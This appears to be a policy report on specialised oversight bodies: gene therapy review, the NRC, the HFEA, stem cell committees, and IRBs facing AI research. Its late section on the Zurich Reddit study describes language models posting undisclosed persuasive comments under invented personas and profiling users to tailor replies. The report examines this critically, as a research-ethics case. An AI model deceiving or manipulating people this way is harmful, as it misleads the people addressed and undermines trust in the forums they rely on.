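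The FDA had claimed authority over gene therapy products in 1984, so by then a trial at a university could need approval from the RAC, the FDA, an IRB and an IBC. The FDA examined safety, manufacturing and, later, whether the treatment worked, and its powers covered private companies as well as universities. It reviewed applications in confidence, while the RAC met in public, published its discussions and could consider social questions that IRBs should leave aside under federal rules.

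Four reviews became hard to justify once the trials multiplied and began to resemble one another. In 1995 the NIH and the FDA agreed that the FDA would take the lead and the RAC would publicly review only novel trials. The next year the NIH proposed abolishing the RAC. After public resistance, the NIH kept the committee as an adviser but gave up its own power to approve trials, leaving approval to the FDA. The NIH noted that the FDA already had that power by law.

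### From every trial to none

In 1992, the RAC publicly discussed every gene transfer protocol (the detailed plan for a trial). It publicly discussed 37 percent of protocols in 2002 and 20 percent in 2012, according to NIH figures reported by the Institute of Medicine.

The Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the National Academies, reviewed the RAC's future in 2014. Its report, *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research*, recommends public review only in exceptional cases. A trial would normally qualify only if other reviewers could not assess it adequately and it involved a material or delivery method new to humans, safety data from an unproven preclinical model, or possible toxic effects that were not widely known. The NIH director could also select a trial that raised serious ethical or social concerns. One trial in children with giant axonal neuropathy, a fatal nerve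 disease, would have qualified because nobody had tested the gene or the route of delivery in people.

The institute also wanted the director, in consultation with other reviewers, to choose which protocols the RAC would review. Under the existing system the RAC both selected and reviewed protocols, which gave it some incentive to create work for itself.

To justify cutting back, the committee argued that the field had matured and that the FDA now had professional reviewers with deep experience of gene therapy. The FDA was receiving 40 to 60 new gene transfer applications a year. The argument was weaker on local boards, since the committee admitted that some IRBs and IBCs lacked the expertise to review these trials, though it expected them to improve quickly with NIH guidance. The bioethicist Nancy King had been more doubtful in 2002, observing that even the busier IRBs saw few gene transfer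 trials and probably had to relearn the subject from time to time. Hospital ethics committees with three cases a year have the same difficulty.

In 2018 the NIH proposed to stop collecting and reviewing individual protocols altogether, saying that this duplicated other reporting. The change took effect in April 2019. The NIH renamed the RAC the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee and asked it to advise on emerging biotechnologies in general. The FDA, IRBs and IBCs continued to review gene transfer trials.

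### Was it safe to fold the review back?

The record for laboratory work looks good. According to the National Library of Medicine, nobody accidentally created a new epidemic pathogen in three decades of recombinant DNA research. That could be because containment worked or because the danger was never large, and we can't tell which from the record alone. Fredrickson thought it unfair to judge Asilomar by hazards that failed to appear, since nobody there could have known that they wouldn't.

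Gene transfer is a harder test because a patient died. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder, died in September 1999 in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania after researchers injected him with a modified virus carrying a corrective gene. The NIH had given up its power to approve such trials two years earlier, so his death could be read as evidence that it did so too soon.

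The timing of the review complicates that reading, because the RAC approved the Pennsylvania protocol in December 1995, while it still had a formal say. Its special review did not prevent the patient's death. Most of the failures that investigators later found occurred once the trial was running. The researchers had changed the protocol without approval, kept poor records and failed to report adverse events properly. The consent documents had omissions, some investigators had conflicts of interest, and the university's IRB had too few resources.

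The division of labour between the agencies had also failed. Many gene therapy researchers were reporting adverse events to the FDA but not to the NIH, and the FDA was not passing on enough of what it knew. As a result, the RAC, the only body that discussed such trials in public, was missing much of the evidence. A committee that approved every protocol in advance would have been missing the same evidence.

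Later reforms addressed this problem. From 2000 the RAC held its public reviews before local boards made their decisions, so that the boards could use its advice. In 2001 the NIH and the FDA adopted the same forms and definitions for adverse events, and in 2004 they opened a shared database of trials. A group of RAC members met every quarter to look for patterns across studies, which no single hospital could do. By the time the Institute of Medicine recommended cutting back case review in 2014, the agencies could notice trouble much more easily than in 1999.

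The history supports folding special review back into ordinary review under fairly demanding conditions. The FDA had binding authority over every trial, public or private, and a specialist staff that saw dozens of new applications a year. Reducing special review took more than two decades, and the most important repair to oversight came only after a death. The evidence that the last reduction did no harm is weak. The Institute of Medicine pointed to Britain, which had moved most of its gene therapy committee's duties to other reviewers, but the reports of faster approvals and unchanged safety there came from people working in drug development, who had an interest in the answer.

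Patients and outside scientists also lost the public discussion of risky trials before they start, which the FDA does not replace. The IBCs, which still have to approve these trials locally, inspire less confidence than the FDA. Their record since 2001 is uneven, and ABSA International (2026), the biosafety profession's association, urged the NIH to strengthen and professionalise them as part of a proposed new biosafety policy.

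## Bodies built for one technology: nuclear power, embryos and stem cells

The United States opened a federal commission for nuclear power two years before Senator Kennedy proposed one for genetic engineering. Britain created a national authority for fertility treatment and embryo research in 1990. From 2005, American universities set up special committees for research on human embryonic stem cells, alongside their existing IRBs and IBCs.

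| | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) | Stem cell committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it | President Nixon, 1973 | Warnock committee, July 1984 | US National Academies, April 2005 |
| Legal basis | Act of 11 October 1974 | Act of 1 November 1990 | No federal law; some state rules |
| Started work | 19 January 1975 | 1 August 1991 | Within a year or two at leading universities |
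| Staff | 2,199 (end of 1975) | 88 (March 2026) | Mostly unpaid academics |
| Money | $148 million budget (fiscal 1975) | £6.8 million operating income (2025-26) | Each university paid for its own |

The NRC opened 100 days after President Ford signed the law, according to the dates in its *Annual Report 1975*. It could start that quickly because it took over an existing regulatory staff. The HFEA opened nine months after its Act passed, but the government and Parliament had taken more than six years to act on the report that proposed it. In the meantime, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists ran a voluntary licensing body, which inspected clinics but had no legal power to close them. The universities could set up their committees quickly and without legislation because the members were their own employees.

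### An agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage the new industry and to regulate it. The AEC's commissioners tried to manage this conflict by separating the regulators from the rest of the agency. GAO's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), a review by Congress's auditors, traces the steps: the regulators got their own organisation in 1957, a separate directorate in 1961, offices in another town in 1963 and an operating budget in 1971. By then they were about as independent as they could be while still part of the AEC.

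They still worked for commissioners who wanted reactors built. A short history by the NRC describes the effect on safety research. By the late 1960s, engineers knew that if a large reactor lost its cooling water, the molten fuel might break through the containment building. Public safety therefore depended on the emergency cooling system, which nobody had tested at full scale. The AEC was planning an experimental reactor for such tests but diverted money from this and other safety work to the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses.

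In small-scale experiments in 1970 and 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency coolant ran out through the break without reaching the core. The apparatus was only a rough model of a power reactor, so the result was worrying but not conclusive. The AEC tried to keep the result from the public and even withheld it from the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy. It then issued interim rules, hoping to settle the matter quietly, but had to hold hearings that lasted 135 days.

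Congress created the NRC with support from both people who expected stricter regulation and people who expected faster licensing. One critic said that letting the AEC regulate nuclear power was "like letting the fox guard the henhouse". NRC historians note that the industry's supporters also wanted a separate regulator, and Nixon hoped that one would license plants faster during the energy crisis.

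### The staff came too

The most important change was that the final say passed to the NRC's commissioners, who had no development programme. The AEC's commissioners had one, and could set their regulators' advice aside for its sake.

Almost everything else stayed the same. Four of the first five commissioners had ties to the AEC. The first chairman had been an AEC commissioner, the second its general counsel, and the NRC's executive director its deputy head of regulation. Most of the early staff also came from the AEC, partly because the law protected their jobs and partly because someone had to keep licensing plants during the transition.

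Their experience was useful immediately, for work a newly recruited staff could hardly have done. The NRC was less than two weeks old when inspectors found hairline cracks in safety pipes at several plants, and it ordered the owners of 23 reactors to inspect similar piping within 20 days.

But the staff also kept the AEC's habits. GAO called the NRC's first five years "slow, indecisive, and cautious—in a word, complacent". The agency still relied heavily on companies to find their own faults, and it sometimes reduced the penalties its staff proposed. Before 1979 it saw little need for emergency plans in the towns around reactors. GAO thought it unrealistic to expect former AEC regulators to question policies they had spent years writing. It put more of the blame on the commissioners, who could have ordered a review but did not. Four of the five commissioners broadly accepted the criticism.

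The auditors also found that the NRC's goals were too vague to measure, so the agency could judge itself only by whether it met its own schedules, including those for licensing, or by events such as accidents. Biber's argument about agencies that favour measurable work therefore seems to apply even to an agency with a single mission.

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the signs and cut the flow of emergency coolant, and about half the core melted. The containment held and very little radiation escaped. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. The NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks and on equipment, and paid much less attention to small failures and to the people in the control room.

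After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC placed at least two inspectors at every plant, tightened operator training and opened an office to study operating data from all reactors. The NIH and the FDA took similar steps for gene transfer trials after Jesse Gelsinger's death. In both cases, the overseers had reviewed designs or protocols carefully but learned too little from how the reactors and trials went after approval.

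A presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident recommended replacing the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with one administrator. President Jimmy Carter kept the five-member commission and promised to strengthen it.

### The opposite complaint

Critics now more often say that the NRC is too cautious. In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Trump accused it of guarding against remote risks without regard for the drawbacks of having fewer reactors. The agency did not approve construction of any new power reactor between 1978 and 2012. It also charges applicants by the hour, at a rate of more than $300 in 2025, so longer reviews cost them more.

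The complaint has a reasonable argument behind it. People will blame a regulator if a reactor it licensed melts down, but few will blame it if a coal plant keeps running because a company gave up on building a reactor, even though coal smoke also kills people. An agency responsible only for safety therefore has good reason to ask for one more study.

It is much harder to show that the 1974 split caused the long gap in construction. GAO notes that utilities began cancelling and postponing large numbers of plants in 1974, before the NRC existed, because electricity demand was growing more slowly and their finances were worsening. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later found that indirect costs, such as supervising labour, explained more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules can raise indirect costs too, so the regulator may still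 have contributed, but an overcautious agency is a less convincing explanation on its own.

The new NRC set out to shorten licensing reviews, which its 1975 annual report lists among its main objectives. That year the agency let companies begin limited work at the sites of 19 proposed reactors, which allowed construction to start an average of seven months sooner than before.

The executive order set an 18-month limit for deciding on a new reactor, and the NRC has spent 2026 rewriting its rules to comply. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from the summer. In October the agency finalised a rule that lets companies support applications for commercial reactors with test data from demonstration reactors run by the Departments of Energy and War (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Applicants must still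 meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

The Department of Energy inherited the AEC's development work, so the rule brings some of the promoter's evidence back into the regulator's reviews. This can avoid duplicate tests, but only if the NRC's staff have the time and confidence to challenge what the department gives them.

In November the NRC narrowed the work of its independent safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which will concentrate on new designs and significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supports the new rule. The RAC went through the same change in 1995, when it began to review only novel gene transfer trials.

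Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the 2025 order as directing the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, which is close to the job Congress took away from the regulators in 1974. Changing the agency's priorities has been easier than abolishing it. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) recounts that the NRC survived an attempt to dismantle it in the early 1980s.

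### Britain licenses embryo research

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in England in 1978. No British law covered embryos in a laboratory. The General Medical Council could discipline a doctor, and a local ethics committee could advise on a study, but neither could set a national limit on how long scientists could keep an embryo alive.

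In 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider the question. Its 1984 report recommended allowing embryo research up to 14 days after fertilisation, under a statutory licensing authority with a lay chair and many lay members. Several members dissented, opposing some or all of the research. In 1985 a private member's bill to ban embryo research won a large majority in the House of Commons but ran out of time. Over the following years, scientists argued for regulation instead of a ban.

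The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create or keep a human embryo outside the body without a licence. The Act bars doctors and embryo researchers from serving as chair or deputy chair of the licensing authority, but requires that they hold at least a third and fewer than half of the other seats. These rules avoided the main weakness of the early RAC, a committee of scientists judging work in their own field.

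A clinic or laboratory that wants a licence applies to the HFEA, which inspects it and sends a report to a licensing panel or committee. The panel can grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse it. HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026) gives the current workload:

- 136 active clinics and research establishments, with inspections every two years
- 92 inspections in the year
- 60 working days, on average, from an inspection to a licensing decision, against a target of 80
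- 1,064 incident reports from clinics, including near misses

The authority has the equivalent of 85 full-time staff, or about one for every 1.6 establishments. Some of these staff run the register of donors and treatments, which lets people conceived with donated eggs or sperm ask about their origins. Voluntary or local reviewers would have struggled to keep a national record like this for several decades.

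Even at this staffing level, the HFEA has trouble when its caseload jumps. Clinics need its permission to test embryos for each new inherited condition, and the number of these applications it processed rose from 45 to 84 in a year. It handled only 34 percent of them within its target of 60 working days.

### Who pays for the HFEA

About 85 percent of the HFEA's funding comes from licence and treatment fees and bank interest, and the government provides the rest. The HFEA charges clinics partly by the number of treatments, so its income falls when they treat fewer patients. This happened in 2025-26, when income fell from £7 million to £6.8 million. Operating expenditure rose by 20 percent that year, partly because the HFEA was replacing old computer systems, a project the government helped to fund. The HFEA delayed recruitment and asked the health department to cover the shortfall.

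A few clinics had not yet submitted records of billable treatments, some from as far back as September 2021, so the HFEA sent them estimated bills. Its *Business Plan 2026-27* includes a review of the fees.

Treatment fees protect the HFEA from some budget cuts, but they also give it a financial interest in the industry's growth. Parliament reduced this danger by having ministers, not clinics, appoint the HFEA's members, and by giving it no duty to promote fertility treatment.

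### Two attempts to merge it

In 2004 the government planned to merge the HFEA with the regulator of human tissue. In 2007 a parliamentary committee examining the draft law objected that a combined authority would lose specialist knowledge, and ministers dropped the plan.

The coalition government of 2010 tried again as part of a campaign to cut the number of public bodies. It proposed moving most of the HFEA's work to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes in England, and research approval to a new health research agency. The government wanted to save money and spare clinics from dealing with several inspectors.

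The Care Quality Commission, the proposed host, was struggling. It had recently taken on thousands of care providers and had failed to act on warnings of abuse at a private hospital near Bristol. In 2012 the House of Commons public accounts committee said the Commission should not take over the HFEA's work. Most respondents to the government's consultation that year also opposed the transfer. They feared a loss of expertise and public confidence, and they objected to separating the regulation of treatment from that of research when both involve the same embryos. The two bodies also covered different territory, since the HFEA regulates across the United Kingdom and the Commission only in England.

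In January 2013 ministers kept the HFEA and ordered a review of how it could work more efficiently. The episode shows that the condition of the host body matters as much as the idea of a merger. A well-run hospital inspectorate with a fertility division might have done the HFEA's job, but no such inspectorate existed in 2012.

### Mitochondrial donation

The HFEA's most difficult case began soon after the agency learned of the plan to abolish it. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, carry a small amount of DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. Researchers in Newcastle wanted to move the parents' nuclear DNA from a fertilised egg into a donor's fertilised egg with healthy mitochondria. A child born this way has DNA from three people, and a girl could pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA on to her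 own children.

The government asked the HFEA to test public opinion, and the authority consulted the public in 2012 through surveys, workshops and open meetings. In 2013 it reported broad support for the technique, provided it was safe enough and strictly controlled. An expert panel reviewed the science four times between 2011 and 2016. Parliament approved the regulations in February 2015, by 382 votes to 128 in the Commons. The HFEA allowed cautious clinical use in December 2016 and licensed the Newcastle clinic in March 2017. It still has to approve each patient.

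In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported the births of eight healthy babies to seven women. Six of the newborns had at least 95 percent less faulty mitochondrial DNA than their mothers, and the other two had 77 to 88 percent less. The results are encouraging, but eight young children are too few to establish long-term safety. The HFEA approved three more applications in 2025-26.

The process's one serious weakness was that, for years, nobody outside the programme could tell whether it was working. The public learned of the first births in 2023, when *The Guardian* obtained a figure of "fewer than five" through a freedom of information request. The HFEA and the clinic cited patients' privacy, a real concern with so few families, but other scientists had wanted to see the outcomes earlier.

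In the United States, the FDA would review such a treatment, but since late 2015 Congress has used annual spending laws to stop it from considering applications to start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. Congress could have restricted a dedicated agency in the same way. Britain's dedicated agency provided a trusted route to a vote in Parliament and was ready to carry out the decision.

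### An old definition of an embryo

The 1990 Act described an embryo in terms of fertilisation. In 1996 Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell without fertilising an egg. Opponents of embryo research argued that a cloned human embryo would fall outside the Act, and in November 2001 the High Court agreed. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within weeks. The embryo regulator's authority over cloned embryos remained in dispute for more than a year, until the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled in 2003 that the Act covered them because Parliament had meant to regulate every living human embryo outside the body.

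The same question has returned with embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells and which resemble early embryos. British laboratories follow a voluntary code for them. The HFEA wants the law to deal explicitly with these models and with lab-grown eggs and sperm. It also recommended in 2024 that Parliament extend the limit on embryo research from 14 days to 28.

The HFEA can put conditions on a licence, suspend it or withdraw it, but it cannot impose a fine. Closing a clinic interrupts its patients' treatment, so the strongest penalties are hard to use for moderate offences. In proposals published in 2023, the HFEA also asked for the power to impose fines, a wider choice of sanctions and some control over related services that do not need a licence, such as online companies. Fertility care has since moved further online, and the HFEA says AI-driven diagnostics also present challenges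 for traditional regulation. The government did not take legislation forward in 2025-26.

### Why stem cells got their own committees

Scientists in Wisconsin first grew human embryonic stem cells in 1998. These cells can develop into any tissue in the body, and obtaining them then meant destroying an embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed. Research on newer lines came to rely on private and state money, so the NIH had little influence over it.

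In April 2005 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published voluntary guidelines asking every institution doing this research to set up an embryonic stem cell research oversight committee. An IRB was not enough, because federal rules define a human subject as a living person. An IRB could check that a couple had freely agreed to donate an embryo, but it usually had no role once the cells were in a dish without the donors' names. An animal care committee could assess whether a mouse would suffer if a scientist put human cells in its brain, but it had no particular competence to decide whether the experiment should happen at all.

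The guidelines sorted experiments into three groups:

1. Routine laboratory work with existing cell lines could go ahead after the committee received notice and checked where the cells came from.
2. Creating new cell lines, or putting human embryonic stem cells into animals, needed full review.
3. Some work was off limits, including growing a human embryo for more than 14 days and breeding animals whose eggs or sperm might come from human cells.

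The new committees needed scientists, experts in assisted reproduction, ethicists, lawyers and members of the public. The IRB already had much of this expertise, and the Academies allowed a university to take members from it. They insisted only that the new committee not be a subcommittee of the IRB, because its task went beyond protecting human subjects. A scientist deriving a new cell line had to satisfy both committees, even though they could share members. The Academies hoped that the stem cell committee would coordinate the reviews.

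California gave the committees legal force. Its voters had approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004, and the state agency that distributed the money required the committees to review the research it funded. Elsewhere, most institutions followed the guidelines because they wanted public trust, or because a funder or journal expected them to.

### When the science moved on

In 2007 researchers in Japan and Wisconsin turned human skin cells into cells that behave much like embryonic stem cells. Laboratories could now do a lot of the same work without an embryo. In 2009 President Obama relaxed the funding limits, and the NIH began keeping a national list of approved embryonic cell lines. Local committees no longer had to investigate the origin of cell lines that the NIH had already checked.

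The Academies last updated their guidelines in 2010, and by 2013 bioethicists were debating in journals whether the committees still had a purpose. Some universities gave the work to other committees, while others kept theirs, partly because state rules required them and partly because a few difficult experiments still needed a reviewer.

Because the committees focused on embryonic cells, they also missed a more immediate danger to patients. By 2016 researchers had counted 351 American businesses selling stem cell treatments directly to the public, often using cells from the patient's own fat or bone marrow and with little evidence that the treatments worked. These businesses used no embryos and mostly did no university research, so oversight committees never reviewed them. The FDA had the power to act but moved slowly.

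The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many countries use, changed the basis for review from the type of cell to the type of experiment. In 2016 it called for specialist oversight of all research on human embryos, whether or not the research produced stem cells. In 2021 it exempted most routine laboratory work, including work with embryonic stem cells, and removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research. In 2025 it called for review of all stem cell-based embryo models and prohibited growing one to the point where it could survive as a baby.

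Universities that had kept their committees already had people who could review the new models. Universities that had closed theirs needed to recruit developmental biologists, ethicists and lay members again, or ask an IRB to judge work that involved no human subjects.

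## Institutional review boards, from clinical trials to AI research

In February 1966 the US Surgeon General began requiring a committee at the researcher's own institution to review any study on people funded by a Public Health Service grant before the study could begin. These committees were the forerunners of today's institutional review boards (IRBs).

The policy applied to outside grantees and did not stop a study the Service was running itself. Since 1932 its doctors had been observing hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, some with syphilis and some without, to record the course of the disease. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the doctors did not offer it to the men who needed it until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972.

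Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) describes the resulting system. Institutions seeking federal health department money for biomedical or behavioural research on people had to set up an IRB. In 1991 the department and other agencies adopted shared regulations called the Common Rule, and 20 departments and agencies now follow some version of it.

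### New kinds of research

Because the 1974 Act covered behavioural research, boards with a medical background also had to judge questionnaires, interviews and classroom experiments. That year's regulations contained no exemptions, according to a National Academies Press comparison of successive versions. New regulations in 1981 exempted most low-risk surveys and interviews. The 2017 revision exempted more work and stopped counting oral history and journalism as research. These changes left the boards with fewer projects to review, and some of the exemptions now cover AI research too.

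Large drug trials caused a different problem, because a trial at 40 hospitals could need approval from 40 boards, which did not always agree. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, followed one observational study through review at 43 Veterans Affairs sites. They had designed it to qualify for expedited review, in which one experienced member can approve a low-risk project. Ten sites handled it that way, 31 required a full board review, one exempted it and one rejected it as too risky. The approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months.

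The government's remedy was to have one board review the whole study. The NIH announced this policy in 2016 for the multi-site research it funds, and since 2020 the Common Rule has required it for most research involving several institutions. A single board avoids the contradictions that can arise among 43 boards, but it may know little about the places where the research happens. GAO interviewed four boards at research institutions that also reviewed studies for others, and none routinely visited those outside studies.

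The internet then let researchers study the posts of millions of people without meeting them. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a finding that only 13.9 percent of a sample of studies using Reddit, a large discussion site, mentioned ethics review. Many of the others were probably exempt or not covered by the rules, so the figure is not evidence of wrongdoing.

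### Volunteers and companies

Most members of university and hospital boards are unpaid and have other jobs. GAO cites a survey of 263 government, hospital and university boards in which full review took an average of 44 days at university boards and 25 at government boards. Some of the delay occurs because boards try to improve a study's design as well as check its risks.

Nobody has a reliable count of the boards' workload. The health department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) keeps a register in which each board reports how many projects it reviewed. GAO found 96 organisations that had entered identical numbers for each of their boards, 301 boards in all. One organisation had added up the projects of its eight boards and entered the total for each one. OHRP does not verify the figures, although it and the FDA use them to choose which boards to inspect.

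Drug companies wanted faster answers, and a growing number went to what GAO calls independent boards, which do not belong to a research institution. In 2021 these boards reviewed 48 percent of the clinical research on investigational drugs in the FDA's data, up from 25 percent in 2012, although they made up about 2 percent of all boards. The pandemic may have exaggerated the recent growth, because it disrupted research at universities and hospitals. Two companies with private equity backing, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92 percent of the independent boards' share.

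These companies can pay their members, hire specialist staff and meet several times a week, which solves much of the staff-time problem. They also depend on fees from the people whose research they review. Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that the pursuit of profit or speed could distract boards from possible harm to subjects. GAO reported in 2009 that its undercover investigators had sent three independent boards a plan to test a medical device that did not exist. Two boards rejected the plan, and the one that approved it later closed.

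University boards have conflicts of interest too, because universities earn money and prestige from research. In a 2015 survey of IRB members at academic institutions, a quarter of those who reported a conflict said they had voted on a project despite it. GAO did not find evidence that either kind of board protects people better.

### Nobody has measured whether boards work

Federal inspectors check whether boards follow the regulations, which is easier than checking whether they prevent harm. Even these inspections are rare. OHRP had about 21 staff when GAO reported, with three or four working on compliance. It had inspected an average of seven boards a year since 2010, while the FDA averaged 133.

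In 1998, the health department's inspector general recommended work on performance measures for review boards, and several other bodies have since made similar recommendations. Performance is hard to measure because a trial can go well thanks to a careful investigator or a harmless treatment, and the bad studies a board deters are not visible. During the last revision of the Common Rule, officials considered a central database of adverse events that might have allowed comparisons between boards, but dropped it after many commenters doubted that the data would be valid.

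GAO asked the department to examine ways of measuring effectiveness, such as sending boards mock proposals or having outsiders audit their meetings. The department consulted experts in 2023 and 2024. GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented, but noted that the department had not adopted any new measure. The other three recommendations, on inspections and the accuracy of the register, were still open in December 2025, and OHRP said staff cuts were slowing its work.

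The FDA has made more progress on choosing which boards to inspect. It found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least every five years. Inspecting every board that often would take more than 300 inspections a year, about three times the current number.

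### Two legal limits

Even a well-staffed board can review only the research that the law covers. The Common Rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. Two of its provisions matter most for AI.

The federal regulations on eCFR define a human subject as a living person from whom a researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was recording it or that it would not become public. A post on an open forum usually isn't private under this definition. A separate exemption covers research that reuses identifiable private information that is already publicly available.

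The other provision, section 46.111(a)(2), instructs boards to disregard long-range effects. A board may count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour, but it may not count against the study the harm that others could later do with that knowledge.

Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant trains a language model on public forum posts to learn what makes an argument persuasive. The laboratory asks 200 volunteers to debate with the model, then releases it for anyone to download.

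| | Training on public posts | Debates with volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Are there human subjects? | Probably not, since the laboratory has no contact with the writers and their posts are public | Yes, because the researchers interact with the volunteers |
| Must a board approve the work? | No | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| What can the board weigh? | Nothing, because it never sees the project | Distress, privacy and informed consent among the 200 volunteers |
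| Can it consider a campaign using the model to mislead voters? | No | No, because this is a long-range effect of applying the research |

The laboratory might also avoid ordinary board review of the debates. The Common Rule exempts brief, harmless behavioural experiments on adults who agree in advance, if the researchers meet conditions on privacy. An experiment that deceives the volunteers is exempt only if they have agreed to be misled.

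Boards have some room to consider harm to bystanders, which falls between harm to subjects and effects on society. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by the health secretary's advisory committee on human research (SACHRP), recommends that boards also try to reduce risks to bystanders. If the laboratory's model could send emails to strangers during a test, a board could reasonably ask how the researchers would protect them. But the board could review the project only if it also involved human subjects.

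The Common Rule also lets an agency head apply some or all of its requirements to research that the agency funds or regulates but that the rule would not otherwise cover. A science agency could therefore send AI projects that involve no human subjects to IRBs without a new act of Congress. It would still have to tell the boards what to look for, because the existing criteria are mostly about protecting subjects.

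### Facebook changes the news feed

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw from their friends. It hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another, and software counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words and more negative ones, though the effects were tiny. The users had not agreed to this particular experiment, and its publication in 2014 caused an outcry.

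Facebook's experiment fits the Common Rule's definition of an intervention, which includes manipulating a person's environment for research. But the rule did not apply to Facebook because it was a private company using its own money. No IRB reviewed the experiment before it ran. Two of the three authors had ties to Cornell University, but Cornell's IRB concluded that the Cornell professor had seen only results, not data on individual users, and so was not directly engaged in human research.

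Facebook defended the research as important for understanding its service but later admitted that it had conducted it the wrong way, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. No board had authority over the company, so expertise would not have helped.

### Zurich's undisclosed chatbots

The next well-known case did go to an ethics committee. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The experiment produced 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The forum's users did not know that AI had written them.

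Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that, according to the moderators, the invented identities included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. In one version of the test, a second model guessed each person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts to personalise the reply. The researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

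A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that a faculty ethics committee had reviewed the plan for the Reddit study in 2024, along with three other studies on AI and political polarisation. The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. But the researchers hid the use of AI until the experiment was over and broke the forum's ban on AI-generated comments. The university told 404 Media that its committee's decisions are "not legally binding" (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

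It is still unclear who was responsible. The university says the lead researcher left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students were involved when it ran. But the faculty's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The researchers said the committee had approved the study.

People also disagreed about the harm. The researchers argued that AI persuasion was too important to leave unstudied and that asking for consent would have made the experiment impossible. They said they had checked every comment before it was posted. The commission thought the risks were minimal and the findings valuable. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons, in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), that people in a study are providing a service and must know about even low risks. Dominique Sprumont,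 who heads a Swiss cantonal ethics commission, objected that the researchers had deliberately broken rules on which a community had built its trust.

Sprumont's objection concerns a harm that reviewers can miss when they assess risks to individuals. A debating forum loses its purpose if nobody can tell who is human, even though each person may lose little by arguing with a chatbot. The moderators did not oppose all research on AI persuasion. They noted that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts to test its models without experimenting on users who had not consented.

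The Zurich committee had recognised the main problem a year before the public did, but it could not refuse the study and had no effective check on what the researchers did afterwards. An American board reviewing a federally funded version could have rejected it. The researchers eventually apologised and decided not to publish their results. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin.

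### Stanford makes a grant conditional on a second review

Stanford University created a separate body, the Ethics and Society Review, to address the gap in IRB review of social harm, much as universities had created stem cell committees. It considers risks to groups and to society, and leaves the protection of human subjects to the IRB.

Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed* describes the process. Researchers write a short statement about what could go wrong, such as someone misusing their data, and how they would reduce the danger. Trained staff sort the proposals, and a faculty panel decides which need closer attention and discusses them with the researchers. The university releases the grant only after the researchers complete the process.

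*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the panel's first year, when it considered 41 proposals to a large AI grant programme. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the involvement of affected people in the research, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. All the researchers who answered the survey said they would submit future projects to the panel, and 58 percent said the review had influenced their project's design. The sample was small, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the 58 percent figure is 37 to 77 percent.

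These results are encouraging for a new review process. They show that researchers tolerated the review and that many thought it changed their plans, but they don't show whether it prevented any harm. The evaluators had also designed the process. Researchers have to comply only as a condition of their grants, as with the NIH Guidelines on genetic engineering, so a company that pays for its own research can ignore the process.

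### Should existing boards adapt?

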